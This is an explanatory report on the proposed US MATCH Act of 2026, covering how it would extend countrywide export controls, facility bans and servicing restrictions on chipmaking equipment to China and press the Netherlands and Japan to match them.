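# The MATCH Act and the November 2026 push in Congress for tighter chip export controls

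## Chipmaking machines and the gap between US and allied export rules, 2022 to 2025

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is a US bill from April 2026 that would stop China from getting the more advanced chipmaking machines, parts for them and repairs to them. It would also push allied governments, chiefly the Dutch and the Japanese, to adopt the same rules. The bill came into the news in November 2026, after allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. On November 10, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called for Congress to pass it along with two bills on AI chips. A day later, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) that senior lawmakers of both parties were pressing for tighter controls.

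Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law in which Congress sets policy for the armed forces and authorizes their spending. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, while most other bills fail because the Senate doesn't have time to consider them. A proposal written into the defense bill no longer needs a separate vote, and a president who opposes it can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. This is why Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) included the line that the president "may have no choice but to bargain." Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the rules below, the same way, as part of that year's defense bill.

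### The machines and their makers

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. A fab (a factory that makes chips) builds the layers one at a time, repeating the same steps for each. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the pattern in the coating. An etching machine then uses ionized gas to cut away the film wherever the pattern has left it bare. Inspection machines check the result before the next layer goes on, since a fault in one layer can ruin everything above it. The industry calls these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or chipmaking equipment for short. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of it, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025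 report by the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

Lithography largely determines how small the pattern can be. Engineers sort chips into generations, or "nodes", named in nanometers (nm). These names once referred to the size of a physical feature but now only indicate how advanced a chip is, with 7 nm more advanced than 28 nm. Immersion DUV lithography, the most advanced kind that China can buy, prints with deep ultraviolet light that passes through a film of water. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength. One EUV machine has over 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only one company makes them. A fab without EUV can still reach 7 nm with immersion machines, but the process takes more steps and spoils more chips. US rules treat a logic chip (a processor) as an advanced-node chip at 16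 or 14 nm and below, and set separate thresholds for memory.

Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes about 83 percent of lithography machines and all of the EUV ones. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with it mainly in older types. Applied Materials, in the United States, sells almost every type of machine except lithography. Lam Research, also American, specializes in etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells much the same range as Lam, plus coating machines. KLA, the third American firm, makes inspection and measuring equipment. None of these three countries could equip a modern fab alone, and neither could China. It has had some success with etching and deposition machines but has no commercially viable immersion lithography machine.

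Chipmaking machines need regular servicing after they are sold. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a mid-2026 analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff inside their customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, do preventive maintenance and swap parts. Etching and deposition tools use up gases. The laser that supplies the light in a DUV machine wears out, and an engineer has to fit a replacement from a specialist such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Software needs updating too. An idle machine costs the fab money by the hour, so whoever controls the engineers and the spare parts has some hold over a machine that the customer bought years ago, though how much is disputed.

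### How a US rule reaches a foreign machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules, mainly through licenses. When BIS requires a license for an export, the exporter applies and officials judge the application under a published policy. That policy may be case-by-case review, a presumption of denial or, at the strictest, a policy of denial, under which they refuse the application. BIS can require a license because of the item (it keeps a long list of controlled goods), the buyer (the Entity List names companies and institutes), or the buyer's intended use.

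Putting a company on the Entity List is therefore much weaker than banning sales to it. BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020, but set a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS approved 110 of them and denied 22, with the rest pending or sent back. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely less advanced, though its data did not identify them.

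US export rules apply straightforwardly to a machine shipped from the United States. For a machine shipped from the Netherlands or Japan, the United States can claim jurisdiction in two ways. One is the de minimis threshold, which is based on the share of the machine's value that comes from controlled American parts. For most goods bound for China, the threshold is 25 percent. If a Dutch firm builds a $10 million cleaning machine with $3 million of controlled American pumps and electronics, the share is 30 percent, and the firm needs a license from Washington to ship the machine to China. If those parts were worth $2 million, the share would be 20 percent and the firm would not need a license under this rule.

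The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to foreign-made goods based on how they were made. Suppose a Japanese company's plant in Malaysia builds an etching machine with no American parts, but the machine's control board carries a chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses American deposition tools. The chip is the "direct product" of US technology, and for the machines and buyers that BIS has specified, one such chip is enough to bring the whole machine under US rules. Since every modern machine contains chips, and nobody makes advanced chips without American equipment, a manufacturer can hardly avoid the rule by redesigning its machines. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, called avoiding it this way effectively impossible.

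Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, is the most detailed public source on how US and allied rules compare, but he is not neutral. He worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, and he later endorsed the MATCH Act in a press release from the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). His legal point is well supported, though. The limit on the foreign direct product rule has been political, since Washington could have applied the rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron in their home countries but chose to negotiate.

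### How the rules came apart

The first restrictions were few and targeted. In 2018 the Trump administration put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, and the company nearly went out of business. In 2019 the administration persuaded the Dutch government to withhold EUV machines from every buyer in China. This was an early countrywide control, one that covers a whole country and not only listed companies, and it has held.

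In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, acting alone at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licenses to export new types of chipmaking equipment to China. It also required "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a license to support the development or production of advanced chips there. Earlier controls of this kind applied only to people who knew that their work contributed to a weapons program or some other forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made this hard to know, so it required the license even when the American could not tell what the chips were for. "Support" included services and work on foreign machines that US export rules did not otherwise cover. American toolmakers stopped all maintenance at advanced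 Chinese fabs, both on site and remote.

This clause contributed more than any other to the later dispute with the allies because it applies to people. ASML's engineers in Shanghai are usually Chinese citizens hired locally, not US persons, and nothing leaves the United States when they recalibrate a Dutch machine.

Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 with controls of their own, after long American persuasion. In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped exports to China of ASML's three best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. It left the next model down, the NXT:1980i, on general sale. The United States required a license for that model only when it was going to certain advanced fabs, although it too can make 7 nm chips. On the list of machines that nobody in China may buy, then, the three governments came fairly close to one another. They differed on nearly everything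 else, as McGuire's comparison from November 2025 sets out:

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed only for advanced chips | Blocked for all of China | Blocked for all of China, on a closely similar list |
| Other machines, sold to advanced Chinese fabs | Blocked | Only certain advanced types blocked |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | US persons barred without a license | Largely unrestricted |
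| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of the big firms | Unrestricted, except parts specially designed for machines under countrywide control |

The last substantial American update came in December 2024. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to its list of controlled goods, revised eight more and widened its jurisdiction over items from abroad. Officials had learned that foreign subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers were selling to Chinese fabs on the Entity List, which their parent companies could not do from home. The main change in BIS's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), blocked those sales by applying a foreign direct product rule to plants in places such as South Korea, Malaysia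 and Israel, and lowering the threshold for American content in those cases to zero. BIS exempted thirty-three countries. Japan and the Netherlands were among them because the administration still hoped to persuade them to adopt matching rules.

BIS revised its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024, but by mid-2026, as ChinaTalk pointed out, the second Trump administration had made no substantive change to the controls on equipment. A partial exception was the "Affiliates Rule" of September 2025, which automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. No change in 2025 affected the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan or the work of their engineers.

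### What China bought in the meantime

The October 2025 report has the best figures, because the House Select Committee on the CCP got sales data from all five toolmakers. In fiscal 2024 Chinese customers paid them $38 billion for machines and services. This was 39 percent of their worldwide revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022, the year the broad controls began. Six months later the committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which urged Congress to pass the MATCH Act. That report gives the $38 billion as China's total spending on foreign equipment, which is too low because the figure covers only five suppliers. Chinese customs data compiled by Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank, show imports of $51.1 billion in 2025, a record and 4 percent more than the year before, so the 2024 total must have been about $49 billion.

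Japan and the Netherlands were the two largest sources of China's chipmaking equipment imports in 2025. From 2020 through 2025, China bought more than $42 billion of equipment from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Customs data understate the American share because US toolmakers now ship much of their output from plants in Southeast Asia, but Japan and the Netherlands, whose export rules are looser than Washington's, still supply a large part of what China buys.

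China bought 26 percent of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024, by number of machines. After the Dutch ban of late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero and orders for the permitted NXT:1980i nearly tripled. McGuire puts China's 2024 total at 90 immersion machines, against 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue was smaller, because immersion machines cost much less than EUV machines. It was 36 percent in 2024 and fell to 29.1 percent in 2025. Some of the surge was probably stockpiling, since buyers who expect a ban have reason to order early. A later ban on sales doesn't affect machines already in China, which can then be restricted only through controls on parts and servicing.

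The committee measured the gap between American and allied firms by comparing their sales to Chinese customers that were already on a US restricted list on the day of the sale. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold these customers $786 million of equipment, while Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen 56 percent since 2022, while the combined Dutch and Japanese total had more than tripled. The committee counted firms on the Entity List, but also firms on a Treasury list that limits investment and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, neither of which prohibits equipment sales. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

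These numbers underlie the sponsors' complaint that controls cost American companies business that allied ones then win, but the House Select Committee on the CCP also published figures that weaken that complaint. Many of the Chinese fabs in question were added to the lists only in December 2024. Two of the American toolmakers drew 20 percent of their 2024 revenue from firms that were restricted by February 2025, including those not yet restricted at the time of sale. ASML and Tokyo Electron together drew 19 percent. American companies avoided firms already on the lists but sold heavily to those added later. Lam's sales to listed customers fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to firms that would soon be listed rose by $2 billion. Tokyo Electron does compete with the American toolmakers, but ASML's $2.98 billion cannot have come mainly at American expense, because no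 American company competes with it in lithography.

These figures show two gaps that need different remedies. The first is that allied firms may sell and service machines where American firms may not. The second is that every government, including the US, adds companies to its lists too late. The April 2026 report gives a current example. According to Reuters, Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7 nm production line in Shanghai. At that point it was on neither the Entity List nor any allied equivalent, so it could still buy any machine not under a countrywide control, and this would have been true even if The Hague and Tokyo had fully adopted the existing American lists.

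*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes an older objection to the American approach. It argues that broad controls by the United States alone have led Chinese fabs to "design out" American tools in favor of Chinese and third-country ones, because they no longer trust the American supply. Matching rules in the Netherlands and Japan would cut off many of the third-country tools, but they would not restrict Chinese toolmakers and might well strengthen them.

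Servicing is the hardest part of the gap to measure in dollars because the committee's totals combine it with machine sales, so the evidence is more anecdotal. ASML runs a repair center in Beijing that is undergoing a large upgrade, according to news reports. In 2023 and 2024, the company applied for several US licenses to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two fabs with close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee saw. ASML needed US licenses only for goods under US jurisdiction, not for most of what it ships from the Netherlands or for its engineers' work in Chinese fabs.

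## April 2026: which machines, factories and companies the bill covers

Congressman Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on April 2, 2026. This section describes the text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The sponsors began revising some of the wording within two weeks. According to ChinaTalk, a Senate companion bill from the same month is identical in substance.

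The bill combines two bans. The first keeps certain machines out of China, whoever the buyer is. The second bars certain factories from receiving almost anything subject to US export rules, whether or not it is chipmaking equipment. A sale can fall under one ban, both or neither, depending on how the bill defines equipment, factories and servicing.

### The test for covered equipment

A machine, or a component for one, counts as "covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment" if US export rules can apply to it and no country of concern already makes a comparable product in high volume.

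The condition about US rules excludes very little. The bill uses the term "applicable item" for anything that is already subject to US export rules or that the government could bring under them. This includes a foreign machine with any controlled American content, even below the usual 25 percent threshold, and a foreign machine containing a chip presumably made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already concluded in its December 2024 rule that exporters should presume this of every chip.

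Whether the bill covers a foreign product depends mainly on what China can make. Officials have to determine that no country of concern makes the product both in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of the global market leader's version. If a Chinese product falls short on either count, the foreign equivalent is covered. For example, the Chinese toolmaker SMEE has an immersion lithography machine, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that nobody had confirmed its use in production, so ASML's machines would still be covered. Foreign cleaning machines would also be covered if a Chinese competitor sold by the hundred but was a generation behind the market leader.

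The reasoning behind the test is that banning a machine Chinese firms already make well would cost American and allied companies sales without denying China anything. But the bill fixes the comparison at the date of enactment. On a plain reading, a Chinese breakthrough two years later would not take the foreign machine off the list, and foreign toolmakers would stay shut out of a market that a Chinese rival could by then supply.

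The test does not depend on how the buyer would use the machine, which is the main departure from existing policy. Since 2022 BIS has sorted machines largely by whether fabs need them for advanced-node chips. Under the bill, a machine that a fab would use only for 40 nm chips is covered if China cannot match it. Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office described the countrywide ban as applying to tools for "advanced and legacy chips", where "legacy" is the industry's word for older types.

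The head of BIS and the secretary of state, in coordination with the Energy and Defense departments, would have 60 days after enactment to identify every covered machine and would repeat the review each year. The bill gives them a minimum list to start from.

### Machines on the list from the start

The minimum list begins with all chipmaking equipment, materials and software that already need a license to go anywhere in a country of concern. This would turn much of the current BIS list into law, and ChinaTalk considers it one of the bill's most important effects, because no later administration could remove those items on its own. But Cuba is a country of concern, and the US embargo requires a license to send almost any machine there, so a literal reading would cover all chipmaking equipment. The sponsors presumably meant items that need a license for the whole of China.

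The bill also lists four types of tool by name, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". BIS already requires a license to send some versions of these tools anywhere in China, but it uses technical limits to pick out the ones it considers most useful for advanced chips.

| Tool | What it does | Versions already needing a US license for all of China |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns that Chinese fabs can make | Those that align a new layer with an existing one to within 1.50 nm |
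| Through-silicon-via etch and deposition | Cuts deep holes through a chip and lines or fills them, so that stacked chips can connect | Fast, uniform etch tools for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and some tools for a later etching step |
| Cryogenic etch | Cuts very deep, narrow holes in a chilled wafer, mainly for flash memory | No entry of its own, though some tools may meet the limits for other etch equipment |
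| Cobalt deposition | Lays down cobalt for the smallest wires and contacts, where copper and tungsten work less well | Many types, defined by process, temperature or pressure |

The bill expressly disregards overlay, the accuracy with which a lithography machine places one layer's pattern on top of the last. Dropping the 1.50 nm overlay limit matters more than anything else on this list. Tom's Hardware says the ban would affect ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E, but the Dutch government has already blocked the NXT:2000i for all of China. The bill would change more for the less precise NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs bought in large numbers in 2024.

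Through-silicon vias are the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in nearly all AI hardware. BIS chose its ten-to-one ratio because it believed the ratio fit the holes in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. Without the ratio, the ban would also cover tools for less advanced products, such as camera sensors. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate the market for cryogenic etching tools. According to Tom's Hardware, US rules restrict shipments of these tools to fabs that make advanced chips, and the bill would extend the restriction to every Chinese-owned fab. The sponsors dropped that extension in an April 16 draft.

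BIS gives every type of controlled good a classification number. For the last part of the minimum list, the bill presumes that everything under three of these numbers is covered unless officials determine otherwise.

- 3B001 contains production machines. Most of the entries that BIS has added since 2022 are for tools that it considers exclusive to advanced chips, such as those that work with EUV lithography.
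- 3B002 contains a narrow group of test and inspection machines, including those that check the patterned plates for EUV.
- 3B993 dates from December 2024 and contains machines that help to make advanced chips but have other uses too. Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, described its contents as items "released from stricter controls" under 3B001.

The presumption about 3B993 would reverse a recent decision. BIS moved seven kinds of equipment from 3B001 to 3B993, including less precise immersion machines, annealing and cleaning equipment, and tools that etch deep holes. It then added others, such as a tool that etches the tiny capacitors in memory chips. BIS explained that these machines have legitimate uses in making older chips and so do not warrant a nationwide license requirement or a presumption of denial. Under the bill, officials who wanted to leave out a cleaning machine would have to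 make a finding based on what Chinese firms can make, and could no longer cite the machine's legitimate use in making older chips.

Three related classifications have no such presumption. 3B991 and 3B992 cover more ordinary production and inspection machines, and 3B994 covers tools that can support advanced production but in BIS's view do not need the strictest controls. Most machines that automatically inspect finished wafers, a large part of KLA's business, appear to belong in 3B992. Officials could still add any of these machines under the general test. The ban's full scope would therefore depend on a comparison of Chinese and foreign products across the whole industry, which officials would have to finish within 60 days.

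### Countrywide controls and the countries of concern

The bill calls for a "countrywide control" on each covered machine. Exporting, reexporting, transferring or servicing the machine anywhere in a country of concern would require a license, with a policy of denial. The control would apply regardless of the buyer's identity or record, so a front company would gain nothing by hiding who it is buying for.

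The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The secretary of state may publish a notice adding others from the US list of countries under arms embargoes, such as Belarus. Of these countries, only China has a chip industry that buys this equipment on a large scale. The others matter mostly because someone might send a machine through them to China.

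The control has one exemption, for foreign-owned fabs in these countries. The fab must already exist when the bill becomes law, and the company that owns and operates it and that company's ultimate parent must both have their headquarters outside the countries of concern. Two plants that fit this description are in Xi'an, where South Korea's Samsung makes memory chips, and Nanjing, where Taiwan's TSMC makes processors.

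### How a factory becomes a covered facility

The other ban prohibits supplying a "covered facility" with any applicable item, including spare parts, chemicals, software, computers and ordinary machines that China also makes. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner compared this to being on the Entity List.

A site is a covered facility if it is in a country of concern and makes advanced-node chips. The bill takes its definition of those chips from the existing export rules, so BIS could still change the technical thresholds. BIS changed the one for DRAM, the working memory of computers, in December 2024 because manufacturers were fitting in more memory without crossing the old threshold. The exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs applies here too.

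A site can also qualify because of who owns it or works with it, whatever it makes. Five Chinese companies are at the center of this part of the definition:

- SMIC, the contract chipmaker
- Hua Hong, its smaller domestic competitor
- CXMT, which makes DRAM
- YMTC, which makes flash memory
- Huawei, which designs chips and has close ties to several fabs

Under the binding definition, any toolmaker based in a country of concern counts in the same way, whether or not the bill names it. The bill opens with a statement of Congress's views that lists ten Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, AMEC and SMEE, but that statement has no legal force.

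The clauses that decide which companies lose their suppliers are untidily drafted, though their intention is clear. Only Huawei and Hua Hong appear by name in the binding text. The bill covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by citing "section 5949" without naming the law it belongs to, which ChinaTalk identifies as the defense act for fiscal 2023. That section restricts federal purchases of products containing chips from the three companies or their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors, according to Inside Government Contracts' *NDAA Prohibits Government Purchase and Use of Certain Semiconductors* (2023). Another cross-reference points to paragraph 10, which defines export terms, when it should point to paragraph 8.

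The sponsors looked at whole corporate groups because, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, when restrictions applied to particular sites, a chipmaker could buy equipment through an unlisted older fab and then change its use within the group. Tom's Hardware adds that BIS has to assess each new subsidiary separately, while the bill would automatically cover a subsidiary that SMIC created next year. Huali Microelectronics, the unlisted company with the planned 7 nm line, belongs to the Hua Hong group, so the bill would cover all its fabs at once.

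The wording extends beyond corporate groups to any facility that one of these companies owns or controls, or has ever owned or controlled, and any that manufactures at its direction. The sponsors' press summaries refer to "all fabs run by" the five companies, but this part of the definition covers facilities of any kind, in any country. A Huawei phone factory or research campus would count, as would a plant in Europe that SMIC sold years ago.

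The definition also includes the facilities of any business that has a joint venture, a joint research or development agreement, a technology transfer agreement or a "similar type of arrangement" with one of the five companies or with a Chinese toolmaker. If a German chipmaker signed a joint development agreement with Hua Hong to produce a car chip in China, the clause, read literally, would make every plant the German company owns, including those in Germany, a covered facility. A business that has an agreement only with the German company would not count. By comparison, the BIS Affiliates Rule reached only companies that a listed firm at least half owned.

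The sponsors probably did not want to cut off factories in Germany. The bill's general requirement for "comprehensive" US restrictions applies only to covered facilities in countries of concern. But the clauses on servicing and on exports from allied countries have no such limit, and the definition does not let officials exempt a facility that meets it, though they can exempt a machine. Officials could read "similar type of arrangement" narrowly, but they would find it harder to argue that the text excludes a signed joint development agreement.

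The partner clause could also have large consequences inside China. A Chinese fab that makes only older chips might agree to help Naura develop and test a new etching machine, as part of Beijing's effort to replace foreign equipment. That agreement alone would make the fab a covered facility and cut it off from all applicable items. This might deter some fabs from helping Chinese toolmakers, but a fab that had already lost its foreign suppliers would no longer have that reason to refuse.

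### What counts as servicing

The bill defines servicing broadly, listing sixteen activities. They include installing, calibrating and repairing a machine, as well as remote diagnosis, software updates, training, adjustments to the manufacturing process and advice on good maintenance practice. Under this definition, an engineer in the Netherlands who talks a Chinese technician through a fault by telephone is servicing the machine.

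The present US rule on servicing binds only US persons. The bill's definition depends on the machine and its location, so it would also cover an ASML engineer who is a Chinese citizen. Taken literally, it would require SMIC's own technicians to get a license before repairing an etching tool in their own fab. Washington has no practical way to enforce that, so in practice the ban would bind the companies that supply trained staff, software and manuals.

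The list of activities doesn't include spare parts, but the ban on supplying covered facilities still applies to a replacement laser for a lithography machine, because the laser is itself an applicable item. ChinaTalk found the language too vague to settle whether the laser makers Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering after ASML stopped its visits. The text seems clearer than that for covered facilities, and the doubt is more about whether officials would enforce the ban.

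### Three cases

Suppose a Chinese-owned company wants a new NXT:1980i for a fab that makes 40 nm chips for cars, and has no connection with the five companies or a Chinese toolmaker. The purchase is currently routine. Even the largest Chinese chipmakers depend on ASML's DUV machines for less-advanced chips, according to TrendForce (2026). BIS would require a license if the fab made advanced-node chips, or if the company were on the Entity List under the relevant terms.

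The bill would end the sale because it covers immersion machines by name, the fab is in China, and the fab's Chinese ownership rules out the exemption. The ban would apply even though the fab has never made an advanced chip. The company could still buy a foreign etching machine if officials had found that Chinese firms make a comparable one in volume, because the fab itself is not a covered facility.

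Whether a foreign-owned fab in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an or TSMC's in Nanjing, can buy the machine now depends partly on what it makes. A fab making older chips can buy it, while one making advanced-node chips may need permission from Washington. BIS has treated foreign-owned sites in China more leniently than Chinese-owned ones in some of its rules. For high-bandwidth memory, for example, it presumes approval when the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside the embargoed countries, and otherwise presumes denial.

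The bill would not change any of this. An existing foreign-owned fab would be outside the countrywide control, and making advanced chips would not make it a covered facility. It would still need any license it needs today. The fab would lose this protection if its owner sold it to a Chinese company, and a fab built after enactment would not be protected. The treatment of expansions is less clear. BIS guidance treats each building as a separate facility, so a new hall on an old site might not qualify, though BIS also warns exporters to be suspicious of connected buildings.

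These fabs could also be covered because of two gaps in the exemption. First, it does not apply to the part of the definition about company ties, so a joint development agreement between Samsung and a Chinese toolmaker would make the Xi'an plant a covered facility. Second, the countrywide control restricts exports, reexports, transfers and servicing, but the exemption mentions only "exports". The 2018 law from which the bill takes that term defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. Sending a machine from the Netherlands to Xi'an is a reexport, and a repair visit is neither an export nor a reexport. The sponsors probably did not mean to exempt American machines and not Dutch ones, but it is less certain than summaries of the bill suggest that ASML could go on servicing its machines in Xi'an.

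In the third case, an immersion machine that SMIC already owns breaks down. ASML currently needs no license to send a local engineer who is not a US person, even if the fab makes advanced-node chips. A part under US jurisdiction may need one.

Under the bill, every SMIC site would be a covered facility, including those that make only older chips. Repairing a machine at any of these sites, diagnosing a fault remotely or updating software would require a license, whatever the engineer's nationality, and officials would refuse it. For ASML's staff, the refusal could come from the Dutch government if it adopted matching rules, or from the US government if it did not.

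A countrywide control includes servicing, so an immersion machine in any Chinese-owned fab would lose its maker's support, even if the fab had no ties to a named company. Moving the broken machine from SMIC to another Chinese-owned fab would therefore not restore that support. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the Senate bill, also described the ban as applying to "sale or servicing" at any destination (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). The bill contains no exception for machines that ASML delivered before it became law, including the 90 that Chinese fabs bought in 2024.

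## April 2026: the 150-day deadline for allied governments

The bill would give allied governments the first chance to block these sales and repairs themselves. Section 3 of Baumgartner's House bill allows 150 days for diplomacy, after which the United States would apply its own rules to machines from any country that had not matched them. The Senate bill has the same deadline. Later in April, Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which extends the deadline to 240 days.

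### From enactment to day 150

Talks with allied governments would start on the day the bill became law. The head of BIS and the secretary of state would ask each government for a countrywide control on covered machines. They would also ask each government to refuse licenses to send any applicable item to a covered facility or to service one there.

By day 60, officials would have to finish the list of covered machines and facilities and send it to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees. The bill does not require officials to publish the list or give it to allied governments. They would surely share it, since allies need it to adopt matching controls, but an ally might not get the final version until day 60. It would then have 90 days to turn the list into law.

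By day 90, officials would brief members of the same committees on how the talks were going, which countries had not yet adopted which controls, and what the United States had done or planned to do in response. They would also assess incentives that might persuade the allies. The bill offers no incentives, though the Senate text emphasizes them more.

On day 150, whatever the allies had done, BIS and the State Department would have to issue regulations extending US countrywide controls to every covered machine of American origin and placing "comprehensive" restrictions on covered facilities in China. By the same day, officials would have to certify to Congress that all allied supplier countries had put matching controls into effect, or list those that had not. The list would include even countries that had banned the machines but still allowed exports to covered facilities.

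The word "all" makes the certificate hard to issue. An allied supplier country is any country outside the countries of concern that makes covered equipment, including components. The Netherlands and Japan are the main ones, but Germany could also qualify because the German firm Zeiss supplies the optics in ASML's machines, and Malaysia could because American toolmakers have plants there. If the Dutch and the Japanese complied in full and Malaysia did nothing, officials could not issue the certificate. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) avoids this problem by having officials certify each country separately.

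### "The same practical effect"

The bill accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so an ally would not have to copy the American rules word for word. This option suits the Japanese and Dutch systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), an article by a think tank that supports the bill, explains that Japan's 2023 controls require a license for every destination and do not single out China for an embargo. The Dutch government reviews applications case by case. Either government could keep its present system and refuse every Chinese application for a covered machine, as the Dutch have in effect done with EUV machines since 2019.

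US officials would judge whether a country's controls have the same practical effect, but the bill gives them no measure to use, such as how many approved licenses would be too many. The courts would be unlikely to settle the matter, because the bill borrows a provision of the 2018 export control law that exempts such decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. An administration could therefore accept a fairly weak rule from the Netherlands to avoid a quarrel, while a stricter administration could reject a rule that worked well.

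The certificate's wording on covered facilities is also careless. It calls for license requirements "for all applicable items" with a policy of denial, but does not specify the recipients. Taken literally, this would require Japan to refuse licenses for most of the electronics it exports to anyone. The drafters must have meant items going to covered facilities, which is what the bill directs diplomats to ask for.

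The deadline looks short compared with the last round of controls. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 took effect 9 to 11 months after the American ones of October 2022. The bill allows about five months, or eight with the longest possible extension. Allied governments could move faster this time where they only had to add to existing lists of machines. Restricting servicing would be harder, because both countries have left it largely unrestricted.

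### What happens to a listed country

Once a country was on the list, the United States would have to apply countrywide controls to covered machines and components exported from that country. The bill allows two ways of doing this. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine itself and require a license to send it to China, which BIS would refuse to grant. Or BIS could restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential parts that are already under US jurisdiction. For example, it could let Cymer, ASML's laser subsidiary in California, keep shipping lasers to the Netherlands on condition that ASML did not put them in machines for China.

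The restriction on parts would have a stronger legal basis, because US export rules already cover American-made goods wherever they are. The result for a Chinese buyer would be much the same, as long as the machine could not work without the part and no other country could supply that part. BIS could also combine the two methods.

The regulations would have to ban exports of any applicable item from the listed country to a covered facility. They would also require a license for servicing such items at these facilities, with a policy of denial. Unlike the export ban, the servicing rule is not limited to listed countries. If only Malaysia were listed, the rule would still apply to ASML's engineers, even though the Dutch government had done everything Washington asked. The Senate version limits the servicing rule to items under the listed country's jurisdiction.

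The bill sets no date for these regulations on listed countries, providing only that officials "shall issue" them. The 150-day deadline applies to the certificate or the list, and to the new rules on American machines. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, argues that the bill would put American and allied toolmakers on an equal footing. It may eventually do so, but if BIS met its deadline for American machines and took another six months over Dutch and Japanese ones, the gap that the sponsors complain about would grow in the meantime.

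### How far US jurisdiction would extend

Under US export rules, whether the United States claims jurisdiction over an item is a separate question from whether that item needs a license for a particular buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version in force on August 17, 2026, warns exporters that an item can be under US jurisdiction without needing a license. The bill's definition of an "applicable item" concerns jurisdiction. The countrywide controls and the bans on supplying covered facilities determine which of these items a company may not send or service.

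The bill would lower the usual 25 percent threshold for American content to zero. The Dutch cleaning machine from the earlier example would be an applicable item even if its only controlled American part were worth $500.

BIS already applies a zero threshold to some advanced machines that contain American chips, and to a wider range of machines when the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List or a Chinese fab known to make advanced logic chips or DRAM. Another of its zero thresholds resembles the bill on a small scale. It applies to the less precise immersion machines when a fab will use them for advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exported them has put them on its own control list. An ally can satisfy that rule just by listing the machines, even if it then approves every license, whereas the bill would require it to refuse the licenses.

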